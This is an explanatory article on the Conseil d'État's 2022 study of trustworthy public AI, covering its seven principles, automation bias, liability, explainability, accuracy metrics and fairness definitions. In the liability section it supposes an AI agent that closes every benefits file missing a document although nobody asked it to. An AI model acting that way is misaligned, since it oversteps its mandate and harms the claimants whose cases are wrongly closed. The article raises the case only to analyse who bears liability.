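# The Conseil d'État's Seven Principles for Trustworthy Public AI (2022)

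## The study, its seven principles and how they are to be applied

The Conseil d'État's *Intelligence artificielle et action publique* (2022) is a study of how French public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) and what they should demand of it. The Conseil d'État is France's highest administrative court and the government's legal adviser. Prime Minister Jean Castex requested the study in June 2021, and the Conseil d'État wrote it in its advisory role. Its general assembly adopted the text on 31 March 2022. The study was published on 30 August with a press release, *S'engager dans l'intelligence artificielle pour un meilleur service public* (2022), which publicised the study's seven principles for a trustworthy public AI ("IA publique de confiance"). As advice, the study has no legal force.

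The study covers the state, its agencies, the social security bodies and local authorities, mainly as builders and users of AI and only secondarily as regulators of it. The Conseil d'État uses "AI system" to mean the whole product or service, not just the software inside. It preferred the broad definition proposed by the European Commission, whereas many people reserve the term for machine learning, where the computer infers its rules from examples. The broad definition also includes systems whose rules a person wrote by hand, such as expert systems, as long as they have some latitude in finding a good answer to a complex problem. This matters because a hand-written program that sorts benefit claims can harm a claimant just as a neural network can.

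### Why the state owes more, and how it could owe too much

Firms and ministries use the same techniques, but the Conseil d'État argues that ministries should meet a higher standard because citizens have little choice about paying for public services or using them. People pay mostly through taxes and contributions, which they cannot refuse. They also cannot switch providers, because the state usually has a monopoly and many of its services are essential. So they expect more of the state and forgive less, and one faulty system can discredit the others. The Conseil d'État concedes that part of this is psychological. A mobile phone contract is hardly optional either, yet people mind the bill less than the tax because they can see what they are paying for.

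The study gives almost as much space to the opposite worry, that overstating the risks creates the very suspicion it was meant to calm. The Conseil d'État's example is French data protection law, which grew up after the SAFARI affair, a plan to link several government files on named individuals, and which has left even the word for a file (*fichier*) with a sinister connotation. French administrations also tend to follow rules to the letter, while a small firm will consider the odds of an inspection, so the same obligation burdens the public sector more. A firm can also fund a system out of the revenue it hopes to earn, whereas an agency whose system saves money can expect a smaller budget the next year. If the agency also faces heavy paperwork, it may give up, or hand the whole job to a contractor when keeping the work in-house would better serve the public interest.

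### The seven principles and their European model

The Conseil d'État's references include the ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI published in 2019 by an expert group that the European Commission set up. Those guidelines also contain seven requirements. The table sets each French principle beside its closest European counterpart.

| Principle (2022) | What it asks for | Nearest EU requirement (2019) |
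|---|---|---|
| Human primacy | The system serves the public interest, intrudes on rights no more than its benefits warrant, and has people who supervise it and answer for its errors | Human agency and oversight |
| Performance | The administration chooses indicators such as accuracy and response time, sets an acceptable level, and does not let the service get worse | Technical robustness and safety (part) |
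| Fairness and non-discrimination | Designers choose a conception of fairness, put the choice in writing, and guard against unintended discrimination | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
| Transparency | People know when a system is used on them and can get a plain explanation; its documentation is open and authorities can audit it | Transparency |
| Security | Designers anticipate attacks, from poisoned training data to theft | Technical robustness and safety (part) |
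| Environmental sustainability | The administration sets any gain in performance against the extra computing power it takes | Societal and environmental well-being (part) |
| Strategic autonomy | France reduces its technological dependencies and chooses the ones it keeps | None |

(In its own English summary, *Turning to artificial intelligence for better public service*, the Conseil d'État writes "efficiency" for performance and "strategic independence" for strategic autonomy.)

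Two European requirements have no heading of their own in the French list: accountability, and privacy and data governance. Accountability falls under human primacy, where the Conseil d'État treats a machine's error as indirectly a human one and places liability on whoever controls the system. Privacy is split between human primacy, as a limit on intrusion into fundamental rights, and security. It probably has no heading because France already had binding law on personal data, whereas the Conseil d'État judged that systems handling no personal data had very few rules to obey. But an official who works from the seven headings alone is not prompted to consider personal data, which is an odd gap in a checklist for the public sector.

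The French list makes performance a principle in its own right, whereas the European group had treated accuracy and reliability as aspects of technical robustness. The Conseil d'État argues that the state owes its users good service because they are captive and cannot turn to another provider when an automated service fails them. Strategic autonomy is entirely new. Unlike the other principles, it primarily protects the nation's freedom of action and only indirectly protects the person who receives a decision. The French list keeps only the environmental half of the European group's "societal and environmental well-being".

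### From principles to rules

The seven principles are too general to determine whether, say, a tax office should buy a particular system, so the Conseil d'État derives operational requirements from each. These guide first the decision whether to use a system and then its design. The public authorities write the requirements that matter most for people's rights into binding law. The rest remain soft law, in guidelines and charters that are not binding as a statute is. An administration must still make a real effort to follow them, in proportion to the risk, and resolve contradictions between requirements as they arise.

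For soft law, the Conseil d'État wanted a single set of state-wide guidelines, issued without waiting for the EU's AI Act, which was still a proposal in 2022. It had in mind France's experience with the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation. France had adapted its national law late and in some haste, and the trade body Syntec estimated that compliance cost French firms nearly a billion euros a year.

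A framework statute would have put French firms at a disadvantage against their European competitors unless Parliament confined it to the public sector. It would also have quickly become outdated, weakened France's position in the negotiations in Brussels, and invited lawsuits over terms not yet defined. Guidelines could instead borrow the draft Act's vocabulary and adopt its requirements in stages, for example starting with training data and leaving human oversight for later. They could also list the systems that the state would forbid itself to deploy. The interministerial digital directorate (DINUM), which oversees the state's digital policy, would supervise their use in central government, and Parliament, unions, users and suppliers would help draft them.

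Under the study's method, an administration weighs the value it expects from a system against the known drawbacks and foreseeable risks before committing to it. It takes all the requirements into account and documents how it settled the trade-offs. How much work this takes depends on the sensitivity of the activity and the data, the maturity of the technology, and how bad a failure could be. A very simple system needs only a brief assessment, while a complex and sensitive one needs each principle worked out for the case at hand, with stronger safeguards. If the administration buys an off-the-shelf system, the supplier may already have done much of the analysis.

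The Conseil d'État also insists that safeguards must work in practice. It cites cookie banners as a cautionary example, because the law requires consent but many people give it to make the banner go away.

### No principle is absolute

The assessment only works if the principles can be traded off against one another, which the Conseil d'État explicitly allows. A system that falls short of a requirement may still go ahead if its expected benefits make up for the shortfall and corrective measures limit both the shortfall and the harm it causes. The Conseil d'État argues that an "absolutist" ethics of AI would harm the public by leading officials to censor themselves.

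It gives three conflicts in which something has to yield:

- A more complex model may be more accurate, but it also uses more energy and makes explainability harder to achieve. (Explainability is the ability to tell the person affected, in plain language, why the system produced this result and not another.)
- Correcting a model so that it stops disadvantaging one group may make it worse at the task its owners set.
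- A foreign supplier may offer the better product and leave the country more dependent.

The rule does not rank the seven principles, so two administrations could resolve the same conflict differently and both comply. Weighing applies only to requirements that are not legally binding. If a requirement has become law, an administration cannot justify breaching it by pointing to the benefits, however large.

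One objection is that officials who weigh a list in this way can justify almost any system. The body that wants the system also estimates its benefits and judges whether the corrective measures are sufficient. Benefits and shortfalls have no common unit, so nobody can say how many minutes saved per file make up for an explanation that a claimant never receives. The European expert group also expected trade-offs in 2019, but it said that a system should not go ahead in its proposed form if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. The French rule has no such provision beyond its two conditions.

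The Conseil d'État holds that everyone concerned should define together what counts as acceptable, or that the administration should at least consider the views of users' associations, unions and learned societies when defining it. People who think a system has wronged them must also be able to go to court.

The first half of this reply seems weak to the extent that the Conseil d'État asks for stakeholder involvement only as far as possible. Judges are a firmer but narrower check. A person can challenge a decision that a system produced, although the Conseil d'État expects most such cases to depend on whether the decision was lawful, and hardly at all on the system's role. Challenging the system itself is harder. If a decree created it, a litigant can ask the administrative judge to annul the decree. Many systems have no decree, in which case the litigant may look for an official document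 that sets out how the system works, and show that the document has notable effects on people's rights or situation. A litigant can also use an emergency procedure, the *référé-liberté*, but only against a grave and manifestly illegal infringement of a fundamental freedom, with the harm already done or imminent. Timing can defeat an emergency claim. In May 2020 the emergency judge found no urgency in the case of DataJust, a justice ministry project, because the decree authorised only the development of the algorithm and not its use.

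The Conseil d'État cites foreign courts that have gone further. In 2019 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against a tool that profiled unemployed people. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled against the legal framework of SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting benefit fraud, even though it accepted that the system served the public interest. Both courts relied on hard law: the Polish court on the constitution and the Dutch court on the European Convention on Human Rights. An administration that weighs its soft requirements badly but breaks no law is much less likely to lose in court. If the state did publish guidelines, they would make such failures easier to challenge, because litigants in France can invoke some kinds of soft law in court.

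### What became of the guidelines

They probably did not appear in the form the Conseil d'État had in mind. The closest candidate is DINUM's *Guide d'usage de l'IA pour les agents publics de l'État*, published in June 2026, more than four years after the Conseil d'État adopted its study. The guide largely matches the form the Conseil d'État proposed, since it is interministerial, has no regulatory force, and applies by default wherever a ministry has no charter of its own.

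DINUM wrote its guidance mainly for individual officials using a chatbot, not for ministries deciding whether to build a system. Under its five principles, officials remain responsible for their decisions; choose tools according to the sensitivity of their data; disclose any substantial use of AI; use it only where it helps, taking account of bias, copyright and energy; and get trained. None of the five refers to the 2022 study. The guidance keeps a little of the cost-benefit test by advising officials to ask whether using AI is proportionate to the expected gain, but the worked example is translating a five-line email. For weightier tasks, such as comparing job candidates, DINUM tells officials not to use AI unless their administration has formally approved a framework. David Amiel, the minister responsible, writes in the preface that a survey of 2,000 officials in late 2025 revealed strong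 demand for rules on using AI. Any earlier guidance had apparently not met that demand.

The absence matters more because the wait for the AI Act has grown longer. In 2022 the Conseil d'État expected adoption to take two to three years and the rules to apply two years later, which pointed to a date between spring 2026 and spring 2027. EU legislators adopted the Act in June 2024, in line with that forecast. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, the first eight prohibitions took effect in February 2025, well before the Conseil d'État had expected any obligation to apply. Most of the remaining rules have applied since 2 August 2026.

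The exception is the set of obligations for high-risk systems, which concerns public bodies most. These systems fall in sensitive categories, and the Act places its fullest obligations on them. The Conseil d'État had pointed out that the list of sensitive uses in the draft's Annex III touched most of the work of police, justice and immigration services, along with access to benefits, education, and the hiring and assessment of staff. Under the original timetable, these obligations would have started in August 2026, within the forecast period. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July 2026, postponed them. Its recitals attribute the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of supervisory bodies in the member states. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before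 the obligations would have started.

*AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research briefing updated in October 2026, now lists 2 December 2027 as the date when the rules start to apply to the high-risk uses in Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as machinery. The first date is five years and eight months after the study was adopted, compared with a forecast of five years at most. Even then, most of the Act's rules will not apply to public systems outside the high-risk category.

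### The courts' own charter

The administrative courts, which the Conseil d'État manages, are one part of the state that did take up the seven principles. In December 2025 the Conseil d'État issued a charter on AI for these courts, after their ethics college had given an opinion on the draft. The charter covers everyone from judges to temporary staff and deals mostly with outside generative tools, such as chatbots on the internet. In it, the Conseil d'État acknowledges drawing on the 2022 list and on a Council of Europe charter for AI in justice. The new charter also has seven main principles, but the list differs from the 2022 one.

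Fairness, transparency and environmental sustainability carry over. Human primacy becomes two principles, one reserving decisions to humans and the other requiring systematic human checks. Cybersecurity becomes the security and confidentiality of data, which restores something close to the privacy heading missing in 2022. Strategic autonomy stays but applies only to systems the courts develop themselves.

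Performance is no longer on the main list. It now appears near the end, in the rules for in-house systems, together with the cost-benefit test. Under that test, a tool should go into wide use only if its expected benefits to users and staff exceed its human, financial and environmental costs and its security risks. Giving performance less prominence makes some sense, because a court cannot set the accuracy of a chatbot that another organisation built and can only require its staff to check the output.

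The charter also allows fewer trade-offs than the study did. Staff may not put a secret document into an outside tool, however much time it would save, and no machine may decide a case. This partly restates the law, since professional secrecy already binds court staff. But the Conseil d'État also excluded all high-risk systems from its courts, although the AI Act would allow them under strict conditions.

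## Human primacy and transparency

The Conseil d'État divides human primacy into four requirements. A system must have a proven public benefit in proportion to any intrusion on rights, humans must supervise it, dependence on it must be limited, and its errors must count as indirect human errors.

### Public benefit and the doubts about bans

The administration has to prove the benefit of an AI system and account for drawbacks that are easy to miss, such as the working conditions of the people who label training data, sometimes in another country and through several layers of subcontractors. The Conseil d'État also argues that a public service has a special legitimacy and may therefore justify a deeper intrusion on rights than a commercial system could. This argument is in tension with its view that the state owes more to users who cannot go elsewhere, which seems a reason to tolerate less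 intrusion from the state.

The Conseil d'État was wary of the list of forbidden systems in Article 5 of the draft AI Act. Such lists seem at odds with judging proportionality case by case. EU data protection law mostly balances interests under a few broad principles. It also seemed to cover part of the list already, since the Conseil d'État seriously doubted that the GDPR would allow social scoring, in which an authority rates people by their behaviour. A ban confined to AI would also miss social scoring done without it.

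Real-time facial recognition in public places was the hardest case. In June 2021 the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor called for a general ban. The Conseil d'État wanted very strict rules but thought a complete ban unwise, because police might need it to find an abducted child or spot a known terrorist in a crowd. It even doubted that the law should prohibit the technology by default and allow it only in exceptional cases.

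The final Article 5 makes prohibition the rule. Police may not use real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces except to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. A national law must permit the use, and a court or independent authority must authorise it. The rule does not take the form the Conseil d'État argued for, but both of its examples fall within the exceptions. Legislators also kept the bans on social scoring and harmful manipulation.

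### When an assisted decision is really automated

A decision is automated if the system makes it or the human's part is purely formal, and assisted if an official takes the system's output into account and then decides. Since 2018, French law has let administrations make fully automated decisions about individuals, but only if they tell the person, keep control of the algorithm, have a human handle any appeal, and leave out sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin. An administration that calls its decisions assisted avoids the ban on sensitive data.

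Automation bias is people's tendency to trust a machine's output over their own judgement and approve it too readily. It can turn an assisted decision into an automated one without anyone changing the procedure. Anchoring makes this worse, because an official who sees the system's answer first finds it hard to disregard. The Conseil d'État gives the example of a system that selects people for fraud checks. The system tends to pick those who resemble past fraudsters, the checks confirm the pattern, and inspectors stop looking elsewhere.

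An approval rate near 100% is a warning that officials may not be checking a system's suggestions, but it is weak evidence because they should nearly always agree with a very accurate system. Even an occasional refusal may show that someone is watching for the worst errors. In the Polish scheme for profiling unemployed people, officials overrode fewer than 1% of the system's suggestions. They could have been rubber-stamping them, but the rate alone would also be consistent with a tool that was right 99% of the time.

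The Conseil d'État considers a decision automated if the official lacks the time or the skills to form an independent view, or if the machine's recommendation turns out to be the only influence on the result. An official who signs 2,000 machine-prepared decisions in a 35-hour week has about a minute for each, which might be enough to compare an income with a ceiling but not to weigh someone's personal circumstances. If the official is never in a position to refuse, the Conseil d'État regards the signature as a cover for leaving the matter to the machine.

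*Algorithmes, systèmes d'IA et services publics* (2024), by France's rights ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, discusses Parcoursup, the national platform for applications to higher education. University committees rank the applicants, often with an algorithm, and the Constitutional Council has ruled that the algorithm cannot be the only basis for a decision. In 2018 the university Paris I received 14,777 applications for its law degree alone. Committees have about a month, so they would have had to review nearly 500 files a day with no days off. A committee could concentrate on borderline files, but then the applicants whom the algorithm ranks lowest would get no human attention.

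The ombudsman's other case concerns Affelnet, which assigns pupils to upper secondary schools. In 2021 the system rejected all of a girl's first-round choices. Her parents asked for the data and found that her school results were recorded as 0.000. An official who had read the file should have questioned that figure. The education authority produced no evidence that the commission responsible had been involved. The Défenseur des droits concluded that the decision had been entirely automated, and suspects that many others were too. The case shows that the safeguard can fail completely, but the ombudsman had received only one such complaint, so it is unclear how often this happens.

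The Conseil d'État recommends training officials to be sceptical, but this may not be enough. The jurist Winston Maxwell, cited by France's rights ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, points out that officials may have to justify themselves to a superior if they reject an AI system's recommendation, but not if they follow it. The ombudsman therefore wants binding criteria for what counts as human intervention. The Conseil d'État had suggested soft-law criteria in 2014, but ten years later the ombudsman found that the idea had made little progress.

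Without such criteria, the ombudsman suggests considering a test from the legal scholar Liane Huttner. A decision would legally count as automated if the output is clear, precise and complete enough to serve as the decision by itself, whatever the official did. This avoids having to guess what the official was thinking. But it would also cover decisions that officials check carefully, and it would extend the ban on sensitive data to many social services that need health information to do their work.

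Article 14 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. An overseer with only a minute per file can make little use of these powers. The requirement will also not apply to the sensitive uses in Annex III until December 2027, and a system that does not profile people can fall outside the high-risk category if, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task.

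The Conseil d'État suggests that software could warn officials about an unusual choice, let them proceed, and log the override, instead of blocking them. For the most sensitive systems, it suggests that a mixed panel could check results. A French dental health body was trying this with an image recognition tool. Care providers, patients and the manufacturer met every three months, with independent dentists advising, to examine random cases and reported incidents.

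### Which decisions a machine may take

More human involvement does not always make a decision safer. The Conseil d'État notes that machines already detect some diseases in medical images better than people do, and that a human check can falsely reassure users. It therefore opposes any general ban on automated decisions and would favour them in two situations. The first is a bound decision, where the law leaves the official no discretion once the facts are established, such as granting a benefit to everyone whose income is below a ceiling. The second is an approval that cannot harm third parties or seriously damage a public interest.

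Discretionary decisions are much harder to automate. A planning officer may have to judge whether a building would spoil the character of its surroundings, and it is not obvious how to code that judgment. Automation also pushes unusual cases into preset categories and can freeze policy as it stood when someone wrote the rules or collected the training data. Automating bound decisions carries risks too, because they depend on the facts being right. Affelnet's scoring may have been arithmetically correct but based on a zero that was wrong.

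For the courts, the Conseil d'État chose a stricter rule. Its December 2025 *Charte d'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle au sein de la juridiction administrative* never allows AI to decide. Staff may not use it to interpret a rule, establish facts, apply the law to a case or propose a solution, even in easy cases. The charter bases this ban on judges' independence and existing law. There is another good reason for the difference. A person who receives an automated decision from an agency can appeal to an official and then go to court, but if a machine also decided the court case, that person might never reach a human with the power to decide.

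It is still hard to separate helping with a decision from making it. The courts' own future tools may only do preparatory work that does not affect the outcome, but a research tool that misses the leading precedent can still change it. The charter addresses this by making staff responsible for any AI content they adopt and advising them to think about a question before putting it to an AI tool.

### Carrying on without the machine

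Depending on a system is a problem even when the system works well. The Conseil d'État asks administrations for a continuity plan in case the system fails, and for a way to undo the project if it turns out badly or becomes obsolete. Staff also need to keep their skills, which the Conseil fears will fade as spelling has with automatic correction. The courts have adopted this requirement and committed to remaining able to do their tasks by hand.

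Users need a human contact who can solve their particular problem. The law entitles people to know the name of the official handling their case, but the Conseil d'État doubts that this right applies when a system handles the case alone. It suggests a right to human help for people with an objective need wherever the online route is compulsory. It does not want a general right to a physical counter. The Défenseur des droits goes further, asking that online services supplement counters, post and telephone rather than replace them, because the move online has sidelined ten million people.

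### Machine error and who pays for it

People forgive human mistakes more easily than those made by machines. More than 3,000 people die on French roads each year, and the Conseil d'État wonders whether the French would accept automated driving that killed a thirtieth as many. It thinks a machine should not have to be more reliable than a human at the same task, and that special demands make sense only when the machine does something beyond human ability.

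The Conseil d'État reasons that because an AI system has no will and no real autonomy, any harm it causes traces back to the people or organisations that built the models behind it, even if they acted competently and in good faith. It therefore places liability on whoever controls the system, never on the system itself, and rejects legal personality for AI, including humanoid robots.

The premises rule out the machine as a defendant but leave open who should pay when the supplier, the administration and a hacker may all have contributed to the harm. For practical reasons, the Conseil d'État directs the victim to the administration that used the system, which can afford to pay and can then recover the money from the supplier. An unlawful decision is always a fault, however the administration reached it, and wrong information from a chatbot counts the same as wrong information from a clerk.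 In these cases, the victim does not have to find out what went wrong inside the software.

AI agents, which plan and carry out many steps on their own, challenge the first premise. The final AI Act's definition of an AI system also refers to varying levels of autonomy. But being able to act without step-by-step instructions is not the same as having a will, and the conclusion would hold even without the premise. Suppose a benefits office tells an agent to clear a backlog, and the agent closes every file with a missing document, though nobody asked it to. The office chose to use the agent and decided what it could access, so the office would be at fault if the closures were unlawful.

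The argument is weaker where liability depends on a lack of care. If nobody could have foreseen what the agent did, the office might show that it had taken every reasonable precaution. The victim would then have to rely on no-fault liability, which generally requires serious harm confined to a few people. Hospitals are an exception because they have been liable without fault for defective medical equipment since 2003. The Conseil d'État was open to similar regimes elsewhere and to compensation funds, and agents strengthen the case for both.

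### The four duties of transparency

Transparency matters because people harmed by a system can only complain about it once they know it exists. The Conseil d'État divides transparency into four duties: giving access to documentation, telling people when AI has significantly influenced a decision about them, making systems explainable, and designing them so that authorities can audit them. French law already covers much of this.

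Anyone can request documents about a public system, including its source code, unless a legally protected secret or a supplier's intellectual property prevents disclosure. This right covers only existing documents, so it is of little use unless administrations record their design choices. Bodies with at least 50 staff must also publish online the rules of the main algorithms they use in making individual decisions, but they face no penalty if they don't. The Défenseur des droits reports that some observers think this duty has had no practical effect since 2016, and recommends a penalty and a national count of the bodies that comply.

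The duty to tell people that an algorithm was used has more force. When the administration bases an individual decision on an algorithm, it must state this in the decision, and omitting the notice can make the decision void. On request, the administration must also explain how far the algorithm contributed, which data it used and where they came from, what operations it performed, and which parameters and weights it applied to that person. This covers assisted decisions as well as automated ones.

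The Conseil d'État wants administrations to make AI systems auditable from the planning stage. They should announce their plans early, including likely effects on jobs, and record their objectives, data and design choices. They should keep these records for some time after retiring the system. The public may be given less information about police and defence systems, but the supervisory authority should have access to all of it.

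### How much explanation is enough

Explainability differs from interpretability, which is the ability of those who build or run a system to understand how it reached a result. The Conseil d'État describes several kinds of explanation. A local explanation identifies the main factors in one case. A counterfactual explanation shows a refused applicant what would have had to be different, and by how much, for the application to succeed. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour across all the data, but such explanations are still a long way off for neural networks.

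People may need an explanation even when there is no decision to challenge, as with tax audits. If a system flags a taxpayer for an audit, the taxpayer cannot challenge the flag itself in court, and even an unlawful flag would probably not cancel tax that is due. The Conseil d'État still finds it unacceptable that the tax office cannot say which elements of the taxpayer's profile led to the flag.

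A later dispute shows how difficult this can be. France's commission on access to administrative documents refused to release the model that the family benefits fund uses to score claimants for checks, because knowing the variables and their weights would help fraudsters. It did allow the release of variables from retired models. An office can keep the whole model secret and still give one person a local explanation, but enough such explanations would reveal much of the model.

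The Conseil d'État does not make full explainability a condition for using a system, pointing out that nobody fully understands an official's brain either. It would match the explanation to the stakes, so a city would not need to investigate why its stray-dog counter missed a white lead against a white lorry. It would also accept some obscurity in return for better performance. It gives the most weight to whether the affected person is satisfied with the explanation.

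That last standard seems too easy to meet. Local explanations often come from a simpler model that only approximates the real one, so a person may be satisfied with a clear but wrong explanation. French law also requires more exact information, including the parameters and their weights. According to Maxwell, machine learning can offer only approximate weights, and the Défenseur des droits concludes that using machine learning even to assist decisions is legally questionable. The Constitutional Council ruled in 2018 that an algorithm cannot be the sole basis for a decision if it can revise its own rules without the administration's control and approval.

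In 2022 the Conseil d'État complained that the draft AI Act required high-risk systems to be interpretable for the administrations using them but required no explanation for the people affected. Article 86 of the final Act largely addresses this. Anyone subject to a decision that is based on a high-risk system and has legal or similarly significant effects can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right also covers decisions that the system only assists, so an administration cannot avoid it by overstating human involvement. French law is still broader in that it also covers algorithms outside the high-risk category.

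The courts have been less forthcoming about their own use of AI. Their ethics college, the Collège de déontologie de la juridiction administrative, reviewed the draft charter in its *Avis n° 2025-5 du 29 octobre 2025* (2025). It found that the passages on transparency were relatively brief and covered only in-house systems, not outside tools such as chatbots. It asked whether litigants should be told that AI was used in their case, and whether judges should at least tell their colleagues. The final charter commits the courts to giving a public account of their own systems, and to notifying users if AI one day helps to write administrative letters to them. But these commitments still appear in the part on in-house systems, and the charter does not require judges to tell the parties when they have consulted an outside chatbot.

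## Performance, fairness and non-discrimination

The Conseil d'État regards poor performance as one of the quickest ways to lose public trust in AI, especially when users have no alternative. But good performance is not enough by itself, because the Conseil d'État observes that companies can make a product so convenient that customers worry less about its effect on their rights.

### Measuring performance

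The main performance indicators are accuracy, robustness, response time and user satisfaction. Accuracy is how closely a system's outputs match the right answers. It is easy to measure when the question is whether a photo shows a dog, but much harder when the question is whether an action is good for society.

For yes-or-no questions, a true positive (TP) is a correct yes and a true negative (TN) is a correct no. A false positive (FP) is a wrong yes and a false negative (FN) is a wrong no. The usual measures combine the numbers of each:

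| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) | Share of all answers that are right |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of the system's yeses that are right |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of the real cases that the system finds |
| F1 score | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | A single figure that is high only if precision and recall both are |

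The Conseil d'État illustrates precision and recall with software that hides names in court rulings, with 98% precision and 80% recall. It does not combine the two rates, but an invented example shows how they relate. Suppose a 100,000-word text contains 1,000 words to hide. With 80% recall, the software finds 800 of them and misses 200. With 98% precision, those 800 are 98% of the words it flags, so it flags about 816, including 16 by mistake. The F1 score, which combines the two rates, is about 0.88. Accuracy is about 99.8%, since the software handles all but 216 of the 100,000 words correctly.

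The 99.8% accuracy figure is misleading because nearly all the words in a ruling can stay as they are. Software that hid nothing would still be 99% accurate by this measure. Even the F1 score is not ideal, since it weights precision and recall equally. A missed name can expose someone involved in the case, whereas a word hidden by mistake only makes the ruling a little harder to read.

Whether precision or recall matters more depends on the consequences of each kind of error. A false positive from an armed drone kills or injures someone it should not have targeted, so the Conseil d'État wants precision as close to 100% as possible. For a fire alarm, recall should approach 100%, because a false negative can be fatal while a false positive is a nuisance. Pursuing either measure alone would be a mistake. For example, an alarm that rang all day would have perfect recall but would be useless.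 For decisions about individuals, the Conseil d'État would rather the state wrongly granted a benefit or residence permit than wrongly refused one. It also considers punishing an innocent person worse than letting a guilty one go.

Robustness means that a system copes with ordinary disturbances. A change in lighting should not make an image recognition system give absurd answers, and a broken sensor should not bring down a service. Malicious attacks come under the security principle. A robust system also keeps performing well over time, which is difficult if the cases it handles stop resembling its training data. The Conseil d'État gives a pandemic as an extreme example, because it changes people's behaviour abruptly.

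An administration can measure user satisfaction with a survey. The results give a useful overall picture, but they are subjective and can miss errors, since someone who is overpaid by mistake may be happy with the service.

### How good is good enough

No single threshold suits every system, so the administration responsible sets a minimum level and writes it into its contracts with suppliers. The Conseil d'État gives four considerations:

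- **The seriousness of errors.** If they could kill or injure people, the administration may prefer hand-written rules to machine learning.
- **The extent of human involvement.** A fully automated system has to perform better than one that assists an official, who can discount its suggestions if they know its error rate. (Automation bias makes it doubtful that officials always will.)
- **Direct contact with the public.** Bad reviews from citizens can discredit a project that does not deserve it.
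- **Public acceptance and cost.** An expensive system with mediocre results invites a controversy that damages trust in public AI generally.

The rule of non-regression also requires that an AI system not leave a public service worse than it was with the human staff, ordinary software or older AI system it replaces. A new system should normally improve the service, but if its main aim is something else, such as freeing officials for other work, it must at least not make the service worse.

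The rule is sensible but hard to apply without a baseline. An administration that has never measured how often its staff make mistakes cannot show that a machine makes no more. It is also unclear whether a service has become worse if it is faster but less accurate, or better on average but worse for a minority.

### Does training data have to be perfect?

The performance of a machine learning system depends heavily on its training data. Administrations sometimes cannot use data that would improve performance, because the GDPR forbids it or because the data would introduce unacceptable discrimination.

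Article 10 of the draft AI Act required the data for high-risk systems to be relevant, representative, free of errors and complete. The Conseil d'État thought the last two demands unrealistic. A model may treat errors in its data as statistical anomalies that don't affect its performance. Completeness was hard to judge because the draft gave no reference point for it, and collecting everything could breach the GDPR's rule against gathering more personal data than necessary. Because fines could reach €30 million or 6% of turnover, the Conseil d'État argued that the law could reasonably punish only people who used plainly defective data deliberately or through gross negligence.

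The final Article 10 largely addresses these objections. Data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete in view of the system's intended purpose. Developers therefore have to try to make their data error-free and complete but do not have to guarantee it, and completeness is judged against that purpose. The maximum fine is also lower, at €15 million or 3% of turnover.

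The argument that errors do little harm is strongest when the errors are random. It does not hold when past fraud checks concentrated on one group and skewed the records, and more data of the same kind will not correct the skew. The final article also requires developers to look for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and to take measures against them.

### Choosing a conception of fairness

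Nearly everyone agrees that AI should be fair, but people define fairness differently. The Conseil d'État says that to make AI fair, designers must choose a definition of fairness and record it, prevent unintended discrimination, and make their systems accessible to everyone.

The law leaves designers much of the choice about which conception of fairness to use, and if they do not choose one, the result is left to chance. The French principle of equality does not oblige administrations to treat people differently because their situations differ, and judges step in only when a difference in treatment is manifestly disproportionate.

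Group fairness aims to treat groups, such as men and women, equally. Individual fairness aims to treat two people in the same situation alike. Designers can pursue individual fairness by listing every criterion that counts, such as qualifications and experience, or by excluding criteria that should not count, such as sex and skin colour. The two usually conflict, because making groups equal generally involves treating members of the disadvantaged group more favourably.

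Group fairness itself has several versions. The Conseil d'État imagines 60 men and 40 women applying for 20 posts. An employer who wants equal numbers hires 10 men and 10 women, while one who wants equal hiring rates hires 20% of each group, or 12 men and 8 women.

A third version, equal opportunity, gives qualified candidates the same chance whatever their sex. The study gives no figures for this version, so the ones here are added to its example. Suppose 40 of the men and 10 of the women are qualified, and the employer hires only qualified people. With 20 posts for 50 qualified candidates, the employer hires 40% of the qualified men and 40% of the qualified women, or 16 men and 4 women.

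| Aim | Men hired | Women hired | Share of all men / women hired | Share of qualified men / women hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 10 | 10 | 17% / 25% | 25% / 100% |
| Equal hiring rates | 12 | 8 | 20% / 20% | 30% / 80% |
| Equal opportunity | 16 | 4 | 27% / 10% | 40% / 40% |

No choice of 20 people can meet all three criteria. Equal numbers and equal hiring rates conflict because more men than women applied. The employer could meet both equal hiring rates and equal opportunity, but only by hiring at least five unqualified women while turning away qualified candidates of both sexes.

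The Conseil d'État also describes equal error, under which a system should wrongly accept unqualified men and unqualified women at the same rate. It mistakenly equates this with having equal proportions of men and women among the people wrongly hired. The two differ when there are more unqualified candidates of one sex than the other. The extended example has 20 unqualified men and 30 unqualified women. If the employer wrongly hired three of each, their shares would be equal, but the error rate would be 15% for men and 10% for women. An administration that copied the wording into a contract could test for the wrong thing.

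The Conseil d'État does not favour any one conception of fairness. It considers the choice largely political and wants it to be deliberate, reasoned and open, and made in consultation with others. This seems right, but the record of the choice also has to be precise, because a promise to "treat men and women fairly" would be compatible with every row of the table.

### Discrimination by proxy

Unintended discrimination often starts with records of past decisions. In the mid-2010s, Amazon developed a recruitment tool that learned to favour men from such records, and eventually abandoned it. Deleting a sensitive variable may not be enough, because another variable can act as a proxy for it.

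The Conseil d'État gives the example of a postal address. If many people in a neighbourhood come from immigrant families, an address gives some indication of a person's origin. When officials have refused applicants from that neighbourhood more often, a model may reproduce the pattern even though nobody recorded anyone's origin. This is a serious problem for the kind of individual fairness that only excludes forbidden criteria.

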